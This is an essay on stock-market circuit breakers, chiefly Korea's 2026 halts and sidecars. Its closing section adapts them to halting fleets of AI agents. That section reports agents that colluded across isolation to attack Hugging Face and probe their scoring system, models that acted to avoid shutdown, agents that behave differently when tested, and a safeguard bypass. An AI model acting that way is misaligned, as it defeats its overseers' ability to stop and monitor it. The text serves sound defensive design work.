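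The volatility interruptions are less certain to trigger before a market-wide halt. If every stock opens at yesterday's close and falls at the same rate, the market halts at 8% down, before any stock reaches its static limit of 10% below the opening price. The static limit comes first only if stocks open more than about 2.2% up. For example, a stock that closed at 100 and opens at 103 reaches its limit at 92.70, just above the market-wide threshold of 92. A market-wide halt cancels any interruption in progress, so it takes precedence, as in the US.

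The extra 1% condition on the second level deals with a problem that China's rule had in 2016, when trading resumed too close to the next threshold. If an index closed at 5,000 and then fell so fast that the first halt began at 4,260, or 14.8% down, the 15% threshold would be only ten points lower. Under the Korean rule, the index would have to fall another 1%, to about 4,217, before trading could stop again. That margin is still narrow, but the second stop doesn't close the market for the day.

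Read literally, the exchange's rules also allow the 20% closure only after the first two halts, whereas the US rule doesn't require earlier halts. If the index were down 7% at 2:50 p.m. and 21% at 3:10, neither of the first two halts could have happened, so the exchange would stay open.

### When two companies are half the market

The memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix account for more than half of KOSPI's weight, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. If they made up exactly half and both fell 16%, the index would fall 8% even if no other stock moved, and trading in every KOSPI stock would stop.

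In Korea, a fall in one stock is therefore much less distinct from a fall in the market than it is in the US, so there is much less reason to expect single-stock stops to contain it.

Trading interruptions in the two companies can also keep a fall out of the index, though only briefly. If both are in a static interruption at 10% down and everything else has fallen 5%, the index is down 7.5% and there is no market-wide halt. Two minutes later they might reopen at 12% down, which takes the index to 8.5% down. The exchange then waits another minute before halting the market. A US pause would keep the further fall out of the index for at least five minutes.

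### The count for 2026

The Korea Exchange had used the market-wide halt on KOSPI only six times before 2026. By 26 June 2026 it had used the halt five more times, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026). The halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

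After that the counts differ. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) counts the 6 November halt as the 11th and dates the previous one to 15 October, which would make the 29 July halt the ninth. The news agency Yonhap, which also supplied the July figure, counted the November halt as the tenth, so the two counts had probably differed by one since the summer.

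HeadTopics' *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동, 30년 만에 기록적 변동성 장세*, a summary that misdates the year as 2024, also lists 11 KOSPI halts and five KOSDAQ halts up to 23 November. All five KOSDAQ halts came on days when KOSPI also halted. The two markets had first halted on the same day on 13 March 2020, according to Geum and Kwon's *Temporary Suspension of KOSPI and KOSDAQ Trading... 'First Ever' Simultaneous Activation*.

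On 15 October, one of those five days, both indices lost more than 8% shortly after noon and both markets stopped for 20 minutes, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). KOSPI closed 7.57% down and KOSDAQ 7.65% down. The next day KOSDAQ rose so quickly that the exchange suspended program buying there, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

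Sidecars were far more common. KOSPI had three in 2025 and 62 in 2026 up to 25 November, more than in the previous 24 years together. KOSDAQ had 40. Half of these 102 sidecars suspended buying and the other half suspended selling. SBS's *코스닥 이어 코스피도 급락장에 매도 사이드카 발동* reports one more on each market on 4 December, bringing the total to at least 104.

On 4 December, the KOSPI sidecar took effect at 2:43 p.m., with futures down 5.13%. The 8% and 15% market-wide halts stopped applying at 2:50 p.m., when the last 40 minutes of the trading day began. The index was down 5.04% at that point. If it had kept falling, only the price limits on individual stocks would have been certain to apply.

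### From the sidecar to the halt

At 10:23 a.m. on 7 July, after the futures had been down 5% for a minute, the exchange suspended program sell orders for five minutes. Ordinary trading continued during the suspension, and the exchange could not impose another that day. At 1:51 p.m., after the index had been down at least 8% for a minute, the exchange halted the whole KOSPI market.

Under the exchange's rules, the rest of the day would have run like this:

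1. From 1:51 to 2:11, traders could cancel orders but not place new ones. Related futures and options stopped too.
2. From 2:11 to 2:21, the exchange collected new orders for a single-price auction.
3. From 2:21, stocks traded continuously again. A 15% fall could still cause a second halt, but only until 2:50.

A 20-minute halt in Korea therefore interrupts continuous trading for 30 minutes. The Korea Exchange runs both the stock and derivatives markets, and its rule covers both, so the halt doesn't depend on notifying another exchange by conference call.

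Other days in 2026 show how much the interval between the two mechanisms can vary. The June times below are from The Korea Times and Oh, a reporter for DigitalToday. The time of the July 29 sidecar is from 아시아투데이's *코스피·코스닥 동반 급락에 매도 사이드카 발동…선물 5~6%↓*, and the time of the October sidecar is from The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

| Date | KOSPI sidecar | KOSPI market-wide halt | Interval |
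|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | About 11:40 a.m. | 2:33 p.m. | Nearly 3 hours |
| 26 June | 11:12 a.m. | 12:10 p.m. | 58 minutes |
| 7 July | 10:23 a.m. | 1:51 p.m. | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 29 July | 10:55 a.m. | 12:31 p.m. | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 15 October | 9:08 a.m. | Shortly after noon | About 3 hours |
| 6 November | 9:34 a.m. | 9:03 a.m. | Halt came first |

On the first five of those days, the sidecar ended at least 53 minutes before the market halted. It was a single early interruption and offered no protection during the later part of the decline, whereas electrical engineers would expect the smaller breaker to stay open if the fault returned.

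The rules explain the seemingly odd order of events on 6 November. The exchange can't impose a sidecar in the first five minutes of the session, and the futures must then stay past the threshold for a minute, so 9:06 is about the earliest possible time. KOSDAQ's sidecar came at exactly 9:06. KOSPI had already fallen 8.52% and halted at 9:03. Its futures stopped too, and the halt and auction together lasted until 9:33. The KOSPI sidecar came a minute later.

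In the fastest falls, which happen at the opening, the sidecar is unavailable and the market-wide halt is the only measure that can apply. The sidecar's five-minute delay makes sense on ordinary mornings, when prices are unsettled. But on 15 October KOSPI opened 5.59% down, and traders had already known about the fall for eight minutes when a sidecar was triggered at 9:08.

### Does the sidecar help?

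By the end of July, critics of the sidecar could point to 28 and 29 July. On both days the exchange suspended program selling, but the market kept falling and a market-wide halt followed. Lee also reports the arguments that orders build up during the five-minute suspension and flood in afterwards, and that the sidecar has a magnet effect.

The timings give little support to the first argument, that delayed orders caused the market-wide halts. A flood of delayed orders should push prices down within minutes of the restart. On 7 July the market-wide halt came almost three and a half hours after the restart, and the shortest interval was nearly an hour. Delayed orders may still have caused smaller jumps that these times don't show.

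A halt after a sidecar also doesn't prove that the sidecar failed. KOSPI had 33 sell-side sidecars up to 25 November and at most 11 market-wide halts, so on about two-thirds of those days the market didn't fall far enough to trigger a halt. The sidecar may have helped on some of those days, but many 5% falls would have gone no further anyway, and we can't tell the two apart from the share of days without a halt.

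Trading on 29 July raises a more basic doubt about whether program selling was driving the fall. When the exchange suspended program selling on KOSPI at 10:55, programs were net buyers of 421.6 billion won of shares. On KOSDAQ a minute later, they were net buyers of 65.8 billion won. If those totals reflect what programs were doing at that moment, other investors' selling was driving the fall. But a net figure can hide heavy selling in the last few minutes, or by one group of programs while others bought. At the first sell-side sidecar of 2026, programs had been net sellers of about 220 billion won, which fits the exchange's reasoning better.

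Brokers have looked at what happens after a sidecar, but over far too long a period to judge the effect of a five-minute suspension. In *코스피 사이드카, D+23 이후 낙폭 회복*, 이 (2026) of Meritz Securities counted eight episodes of sell-side sidecars on KOSPI since 2010, treating repeats within ten trading days as one episode. On average, the index had made up the day's loss after 23 trading days. More tellingly, a buy-side sidecar followed within ten trading days in four of the eight episodes, so large falls and large rises tend to come together.

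Frequent sidecars are a problem in themselves because the sidecar works partly as a signal to investors, who learn less from it on a bad day if they also get it on ordinary days. 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, a column written when the year's total had reached 77, warns that an alarm every other day becomes background noise. The economist Shin Se-don complained instead to Lee that nobody objected while the market was rising abnormally, and said that some correction was inevitable.

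The Korea Exchange defends the sidecar as a safety device that stops shocks in futures from spreading to stocks. The exchange is willing to improve the rule if necessary but rejects immediate abolition, according to 박 (2026) in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*. This defence describes the rule's purpose. To show that the rule achieves it, a study would have to compare, for example, days when the futures fell just over 5% with days when they fell just under, and follow stock prices for the next half hour. After 2026 there are enough sidecars for such a study.

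Lee, one of the critics, notes that the United States introduced its own sidecar in 1988 and dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine price discovery. Hong Kong restricts prices in individual large stocks instead. If an order would trade too far from the price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a band. This resembles a longer American limit state, without the pause that can follow.

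### What Korea has changed

The sidecar's triggers appear not to have changed. The levels SBS quoted on 4 December were the same as those in July, despite about 30 more sidecars in between. Raising the 5% threshold would reduce the number of sidecars, but it would also bring the trigger closer to the 8% halt and leave the sidecar less time to take effect before a halt.

The regulator did tighten the rules on funds that multiply the daily moves of a single stock. From 19 August, investors must complete a mock trading session before buying them, and securities firms have stricter duties to keep each fund's price close to its value, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026).

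Such funds can add to a fall. A fund with 100 won of investors' money and twice the exposure holds 200 won of a stock. If the stock drops 10%, the investors' money falls to 80 won and the exposure to 180 won. The fund then has to sell 20 won of stock to bring its exposure back to 160 won, twice the investors' money. When the stock is one of two that make up half the index, those sales push the whole market toward its halt. The August measures may reduce the number of buyers, but the funds still have to sell in the same proportion when the stock falls.

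### Thailand

The Stock Exchange of Thailand halts the whole market when its index, the SET, falls 8%. It did so at 12:18 p.m. on 4 March 2026, when the SET was down 8.01%, and asked brokers to keep program trading off after the halt. KOSPI trading also halted that day.

Korea suspends program trading early to try to avoid a market-wide halt, while Thailand restricted it when trading was about to resume. A reasonable argument for the Thai approach is that prices are uncertain after a halt, and programs that react to price moves could restart the fall before buyers have had time to respond. But some program traders buy whatever has become too cheap, and their buying is most useful when trading resumes.

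The day is a weak test of that idea. Nation Thailand's *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (2026) attributes the fall to panic selling in power companies after conflict in the Middle East made their imported gas much more expensive, and its explanation doesn't mention programs. The halt also ran into the 12:30 lunch break, so investors had much longer to think than the 12 minutes of trading they lost. If the afternoon was calmer, the break may have been as much the reason as the request to brokers.

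Unlike a rule, a request lets an exchange respond to the kind of selling it sees that day, but traders can't plan for the request, and each broker has to decide which of its systems count as program trading.

### India

India halts its whole stock market when either of its two main indices, the Sensex or the Nifty 50, moves 10%, 15% or 20% from the previous close. These halts apply to rises as well as falls, unlike the American and Korean ones. On 18 May 2009, after an election result that investors liked, share prices rose so fast that the market halted, reopened, and then closed for the day.

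The length of a halt depends on the size of the move and the time of day. Before 1:00 p.m., a 10% move stops trading for 45 minutes and a 15% move stops it for 1 hour 45 minutes. A 15% move at or after 2:00 p.m. closes the market until the next day, while a 10% move after 2:30 p.m. does not halt trading. CME Group and SIFMA wanted similar rules for late-day falls in the United States.

Below the index halts, most smaller stocks have fixed daily limits of 2% to 20%. Stocks with futures and options have no fixed limit, because someone who has sold an option on a stock needs to be able to trade the stock to control the risk. These stocks start the day with a band of 10% either side of the previous close, which the exchange widens in steps if trading continues at the edge.

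The flexible bands also let the index fall far enough to trigger the 15% and 20% market-wide halts, which fixed 10% limits like China's would not. The 10% halt still fits poorly with the bands, because if all stocks fall by the same percentage, they reach their 10% bands just as the index reaches its 10% trigger.

The design halted trading twice in March 2020. On 13 March the market fell 10% within minutes of opening, stopped for 45 minutes, and finished the day about 4% up. On 23 March it fell 10% in the first hour, stopped for 45 minutes under the same rule, and closed about 13% down. The recovery on 13 March therefore does not show that the halt rescued the market.

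### The European Union

The EU has no halt based on a market-wide index. Its law requires each trading venue to be able to stop or restrict trading when the price of a share or other instrument moves sharply. An important venue for a share must notify its national regulator if it stops trading that share, so that regulators can decide whether other venues should stop too. In the United States, by contrast, a pause automatically stops trading in the stock on all venues.

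A single index halt would be hard to arrange across the EU. Each country has its own main index and regulator, and investors trade many of the same shares on several venues. Stopping every exchange because one national index had fallen would also shut markets that had no problem.

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but its trading program sold about $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Sweden's main index, the OMX Stockholm 30, briefly fell about 8% and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

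Single-instrument halts did not prevent that fall. An order to sell a whole basket of shares can push every share down several percent before any reaches its own limit.

It's less clear that a market-wide halt would have helped. An American-style trigger at 7% would have stopped the Swedish market near its lowest point and delayed the recovery by at least 15 minutes. Korea's rule, which requires an 8% fall to last a full minute, would probably not have been triggered. A halt would have been more valuable if the trader had not noticed the mistake, because the program still had a huge amount left to sell.

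The most selective safeguard against this fall would have been a firm limit inside the bank on the size of one order, which would have blocked the mistake without interrupting anyone else's trading. In 2024, British regulators fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million for failures in its trading controls.

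## What can designers of halts for AI agents take from exchanges?

Designers of halts for AI agents can learn from exchanges, mainly about how a stop for one agent should relate to a stop for all of them. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Several research groups have proposed exchange-style halts for large numbers of agents, but none of their proposals specifies how the two kinds of stop should fit together.

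### Who has proposed what

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the briefest proposal, suggesting that regulators could require "enforced pauses in interactions between systems" if behaviour passes certain thresholds. It gives the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. The proposal has only one level of pause, whereas exchanges have both single-stock price bands and market-wide halts.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes markets in which agents trade services and resources, and argues that these markets may need strict rules on registration and monitoring. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on that idea and add circuit breakers, which would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The response could range from slowing a few agents to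 pausing all non-essential activity. The paper doesn't specify how many local measures should lead to the full pause, or whether agents that have already stopped should still count toward it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes "tiered circuit breakers" and compares them with those of stock markets. If agents overuse a shared resource, the system first slows their requests and eventually pauses everything. Each step depends on total use, so the steps resemble Levels 1, 2 and 3 of the US market-wide halt. They don't link a limit on one agent to a limit on the whole group.

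Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, come closest because they tested both kinds of stop together. They simulated a stock market with up to 800 agents. One control stopped any agent that had lost 3% of the value of a full position, and the other froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell sharply. However, each control had its own trigger and operated independently of the other.

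### What to measure at each level

A limit based on a recent average, like the US price bands, can miss a fall spread over several minutes, as Wang and Saxena's simulations show. After a false news report, 400 agents sold over about four minutes and pushed the price down 8.2%, even with a simulated version of the US bands in force. Trading did not pause in any of 300 such runs, because the five-minute average fell along with the price. The simulated bands followed that average exactly. The real reference price lags behind it in a fall, so real bands might have paused trading in some of these runs.

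A limit that compares an agent with its own recent past has the same weakness. Suppose a program stops an agent if its error rate is three percentage points above its average for the past day. If the error rate rises steadily by one point a day, it is never more than about half a point above that average. The error rate could go from 3% to 13% in ten days without triggering a halt.

Designers can avoid this with a fixed limit. Exchanges can't hold a stock to a fixed price for long, because a large fall may be justified. But a high error rate is bad whatever it was yesterday, so fixed limits can work for agents at both levels. Someone has to check the work to find errors, though, and some are found only days later. Faster signals, such as the number of payments an agent makes, can partly make up for this delay.

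### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each do the same number of tasks and normally get 3% of them wrong. One program stops any agent whose error rate over its last 100 tasks reaches 10%. Another stops all the agents if the average error rate of those still running reaches 5%. Then a faulty update to a shared tool spreads through the agents in waves.

| Time | Agents that reach 10% | Other agents running, at 3% | Average just before the stops | Average just after | Total stopped |
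|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 200 | 800 | 4.4% | 3% | 200 |
| 11:00 | 200 | 600 | 4.75% | 3% | 400 |
| Noon | 150 | 450 | 4.75% | 3% | 550 |

By noon more than half the agents have stopped, but the population-wide stop has not triggered because the average is back at its normal 3%. Each time the program stops the worst agents, it also removes them from the average.

A stock index keeps a paused stock at its last price, which would be an improvement here. If the company keeps each stopped agent in the average at the error rate it had when it stopped, the average is still 4.4% after the first wave. It reaches 5% during the second wave, when the next 200 agents are at 6%:

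(200 × 10% + 200 × 6% + 600 × 3%) / 1,000 = 5%

Everything then stops before those 200 agents reach their own limits. Counting stopped agents as making no errors would have the opposite effect, and the average at noon would be only 1.35%.

The individual limit also caps the average of the running agents. Since every running agent is below 10%, their average must be too, so a population-wide trigger set at 10% or higher would never be reached. China's 10% limits on single stocks capped the fall in its index in the same way.

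### Adding a count of stopped agents

The company could also stop everything once 100 agents have reached their own limits within an hour. This rule would act during the first wave, earlier than either version of the average, but it would do worse in other situations.

| What goes wrong | Average of running agents reaches 5% | Average including stopped agents reaches 5% | 100 agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
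| The faulty update spreads in waves | Never | During the second wave | During the first wave |
| Every agent drifts from 3% to 6% | Yes | Yes | No |
| One customer's database fails, and the 100 agents that use it stop | No | No, it reaches 3.7% | Yes |

The count misses the slow drift because no agent reaches 10%. In the last case, the count stops 900 healthy agents because of one customer's problem, much as SIFMA's proposal could have halted the whole stock market because of trouble in one industry.

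A combined rule deals with both problems. The company could stop everything if the average including stopped agents reaches 5%, or if 100 agents have stopped and that average is at least 4%. The faulty update would meet the second condition during the first wave, the slow drift would meet the first, and the database failure would meet neither. These thresholds separate the three cases neatly because the numbers are invented, so a real company would have to try different thresholds on its own records.

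The company could also adapt SIFMA's weight condition and weight each agent by the harm it could do, for example by how much money it can spend. Ten stopped agents that approve large payments may be a better reason for a full stop than 100 stopped agents that sort email.

### When agents act together

All these rules depend on agents making mistakes in their own tasks, but agents can also do harm by working together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI models, published an investigation with Redwood Research that August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack (summarised in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to stop AI systems; Perez, 2026).

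Limits on individual error rates might not have stopped any of those agents, because an agent can take part in a joint action without making a mistake. A count of stopped agents would then have stayed at zero. To catch this kind of behaviour, a population-wide measure has to cover what happens between agents, such as contact that should not exist or many agents suddenly working on the same target.

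METR also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the program that scored the agents worked. If a halt depends on a score, agents must not be able to reach the scoring system. Stock traders can influence the S&P 500 by trading but can't alter the program that calculates it.

Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. both recommend hiding the triggers for halts so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Most exchanges publish theirs, which helps traders plan. A company can tell its staff a threshold and still keep it from its agents. Keeping it secret is harder in a marketplace shared by several companies, because each has an interest in telling its own agents.

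Making agents' timing less alike can reduce the need for halts. When Wang and Saxena had 400 agents decide at equal intervals, the false news report caused a crash of at least 5% in every run. When the intervals varied from one to ten minutes, it caused such a crash in 13% of runs. But with 600 agents, it caused one in 97% of runs even when the intervals varied.

### A stop for one kind of activity

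A company could adapt Korea's sidecar, which stops only program trading, by suspending its agents' payments and file deletions while letting them continue to read and draft. For emergencies, Tomašev and colleagues propose switching off high-risk tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves, or slowing the contact between agents. A partial halt disrupts less work than stopping the agents entirely, so the company can justify it on weaker evidence.

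The Korean record suggests two changes to the design. The sidecar had usually ended long before KOSPI halted, so a suspension of agents' payments should last until someone has found the cause, and the company should be able to use it again the same day. The suspension also has to cover the activity causing the harm, or it will inconvenience everyone else without stopping that harm.

A halt should stop an agent from acting, rather than make it do something else. Wang and Saxena also tried a version in which agents that had lost 3% sold their shares instead of halting. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half, as each round of selling pushed more agents past the 3% limit.

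A company could start a similar chain by giving stopped agents' work to the others. In the example, the remaining 800 agents would each have 25% more work than at the start after the first wave, and the remaining 600 would each have 67% more after the second. If busier agents make more mistakes, the individual stops would cause further stops.

### Restarting in order

Just as other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock, a company should restart each agent only after the agents it depends on. For example, agents that check payments should be working before agents that make them. The company could then restart a small group of the remaining agents and watch their error rates before restarting the rest. It would also need a fallback in case the first group failed to start. The US rules only partly provide such a fallback after a market-wide halt.

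A different kind of staged restart took place in June 2026. The US government barred foreigners from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, citing a way to bypass their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in steps, and opened the models to all users after training a filter to block the bypass. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI systems barely cover this kind of orderly reopening.

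The exchanges' 15-minute timer is a poor model for halting AI agents. Waiting can help a stock market because it gives buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't fix a faulty update. Tomašev and colleagues would resume full operation only after someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, but nobody can plan around a halt with no set end.

The individual limits also need care after a restart. If the company clears every agent's record and applies the 10% limit from the first task, a single mistake in the first ten tasks stops an agent. A healthy agent with a 3% error rate has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, chance of being stopped this way. Around 260 of the 1,000 agents would soon stop again, as many funds did in August 2015, easily reaching the count of 100. If the company instead waits until each agent has completed 100 tasks, only about one healthy agent in 1,000 will be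 over the limit by chance.

### One halt message

A market that doesn't receive the shared halt message stops late, as CME's futures did in March 2020. Agents can cause longer delays, because one agent may pass part of its task to others on different companies' computers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track all the work an agent delegates, so that a stop can reach all of it.

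Reid and colleagues describe how a message can have no effect. In their invented example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer equipment, then reduces the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller may already be acting on the deal by the time anyone notices.

Requiring fresh permission for each important action would be safer. A US stock, for example, can't reopen without new price bands, so it stays closed if the message carrying them goes missing. But a fault in the permission system could stop every agent at once, or let them all continue when they should stop. The wrong price bands of June 2024 are a reason to have a second check that runs different software.

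The stop also has to work without relying on the language model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. One of the designs took about four minutes to make a decision.

### Testing together

US exchanges found the data feed's problem with closing prices in 2019 because they were preparing for joint tests. An exchange testing only its own systems could easily have missed it. Reid and colleagues would make joint tests compulsory in marketplaces where several companies' agents meet, because no company can see how the others' agents work. The tests should cover restarting as well as stopping.

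A successful test of a halt is weaker evidence that it will work on AI agents than on exchange software. Perez cites controlled experiments in which AI models acted to avoid shutdown, and an agent might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same task several times, changing only whether it is told that someone is monitoring it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

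An index can combine 500 companies because each has a value in dollars, but AI agents have no such common measure. A 10% error rate might mean ten clumsy emails for one agent and ten wrong payments for another. Wang and Saxena's controls worked well partly because all their agents traded the same stock, so its price immediately reflected the combined effect of their trades. Even then, the freeze on new orders caused false alarms, stopping one group of 400 agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and another group 2.4 times.

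A halt may also leave tasks half done. When trading stops, an order for shares has usually either gone through or not, but if an agent stops while moving a customer's records between systems, some may be missing from both. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak that the operators wanted to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it leaves open what that means for a particular task. Designers could let each agent continue to the next safe stopping point, with a strict time limit, although it can do more harm in the meantime.

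Rules require all US exchanges to halt together, under the SEC's supervision, but no single body can stop every operator's AI agents. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

Methods borrowed from exchanges therefore work best inside one company that runs all the agents concerned. A marketplace can make accepting its halts a condition of entry, but nobody can impose such a condition across the open internet. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to OpenAI's agents.

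The companies that supply language models can stop many operators' agents at once, but only bluntly. Anthropic withdrew its two models from everyone in June 2026 because it could not separate users by nationality. Cutting off a model this way would also stop agents that were working properly, while agents that used another company's model would keep running.
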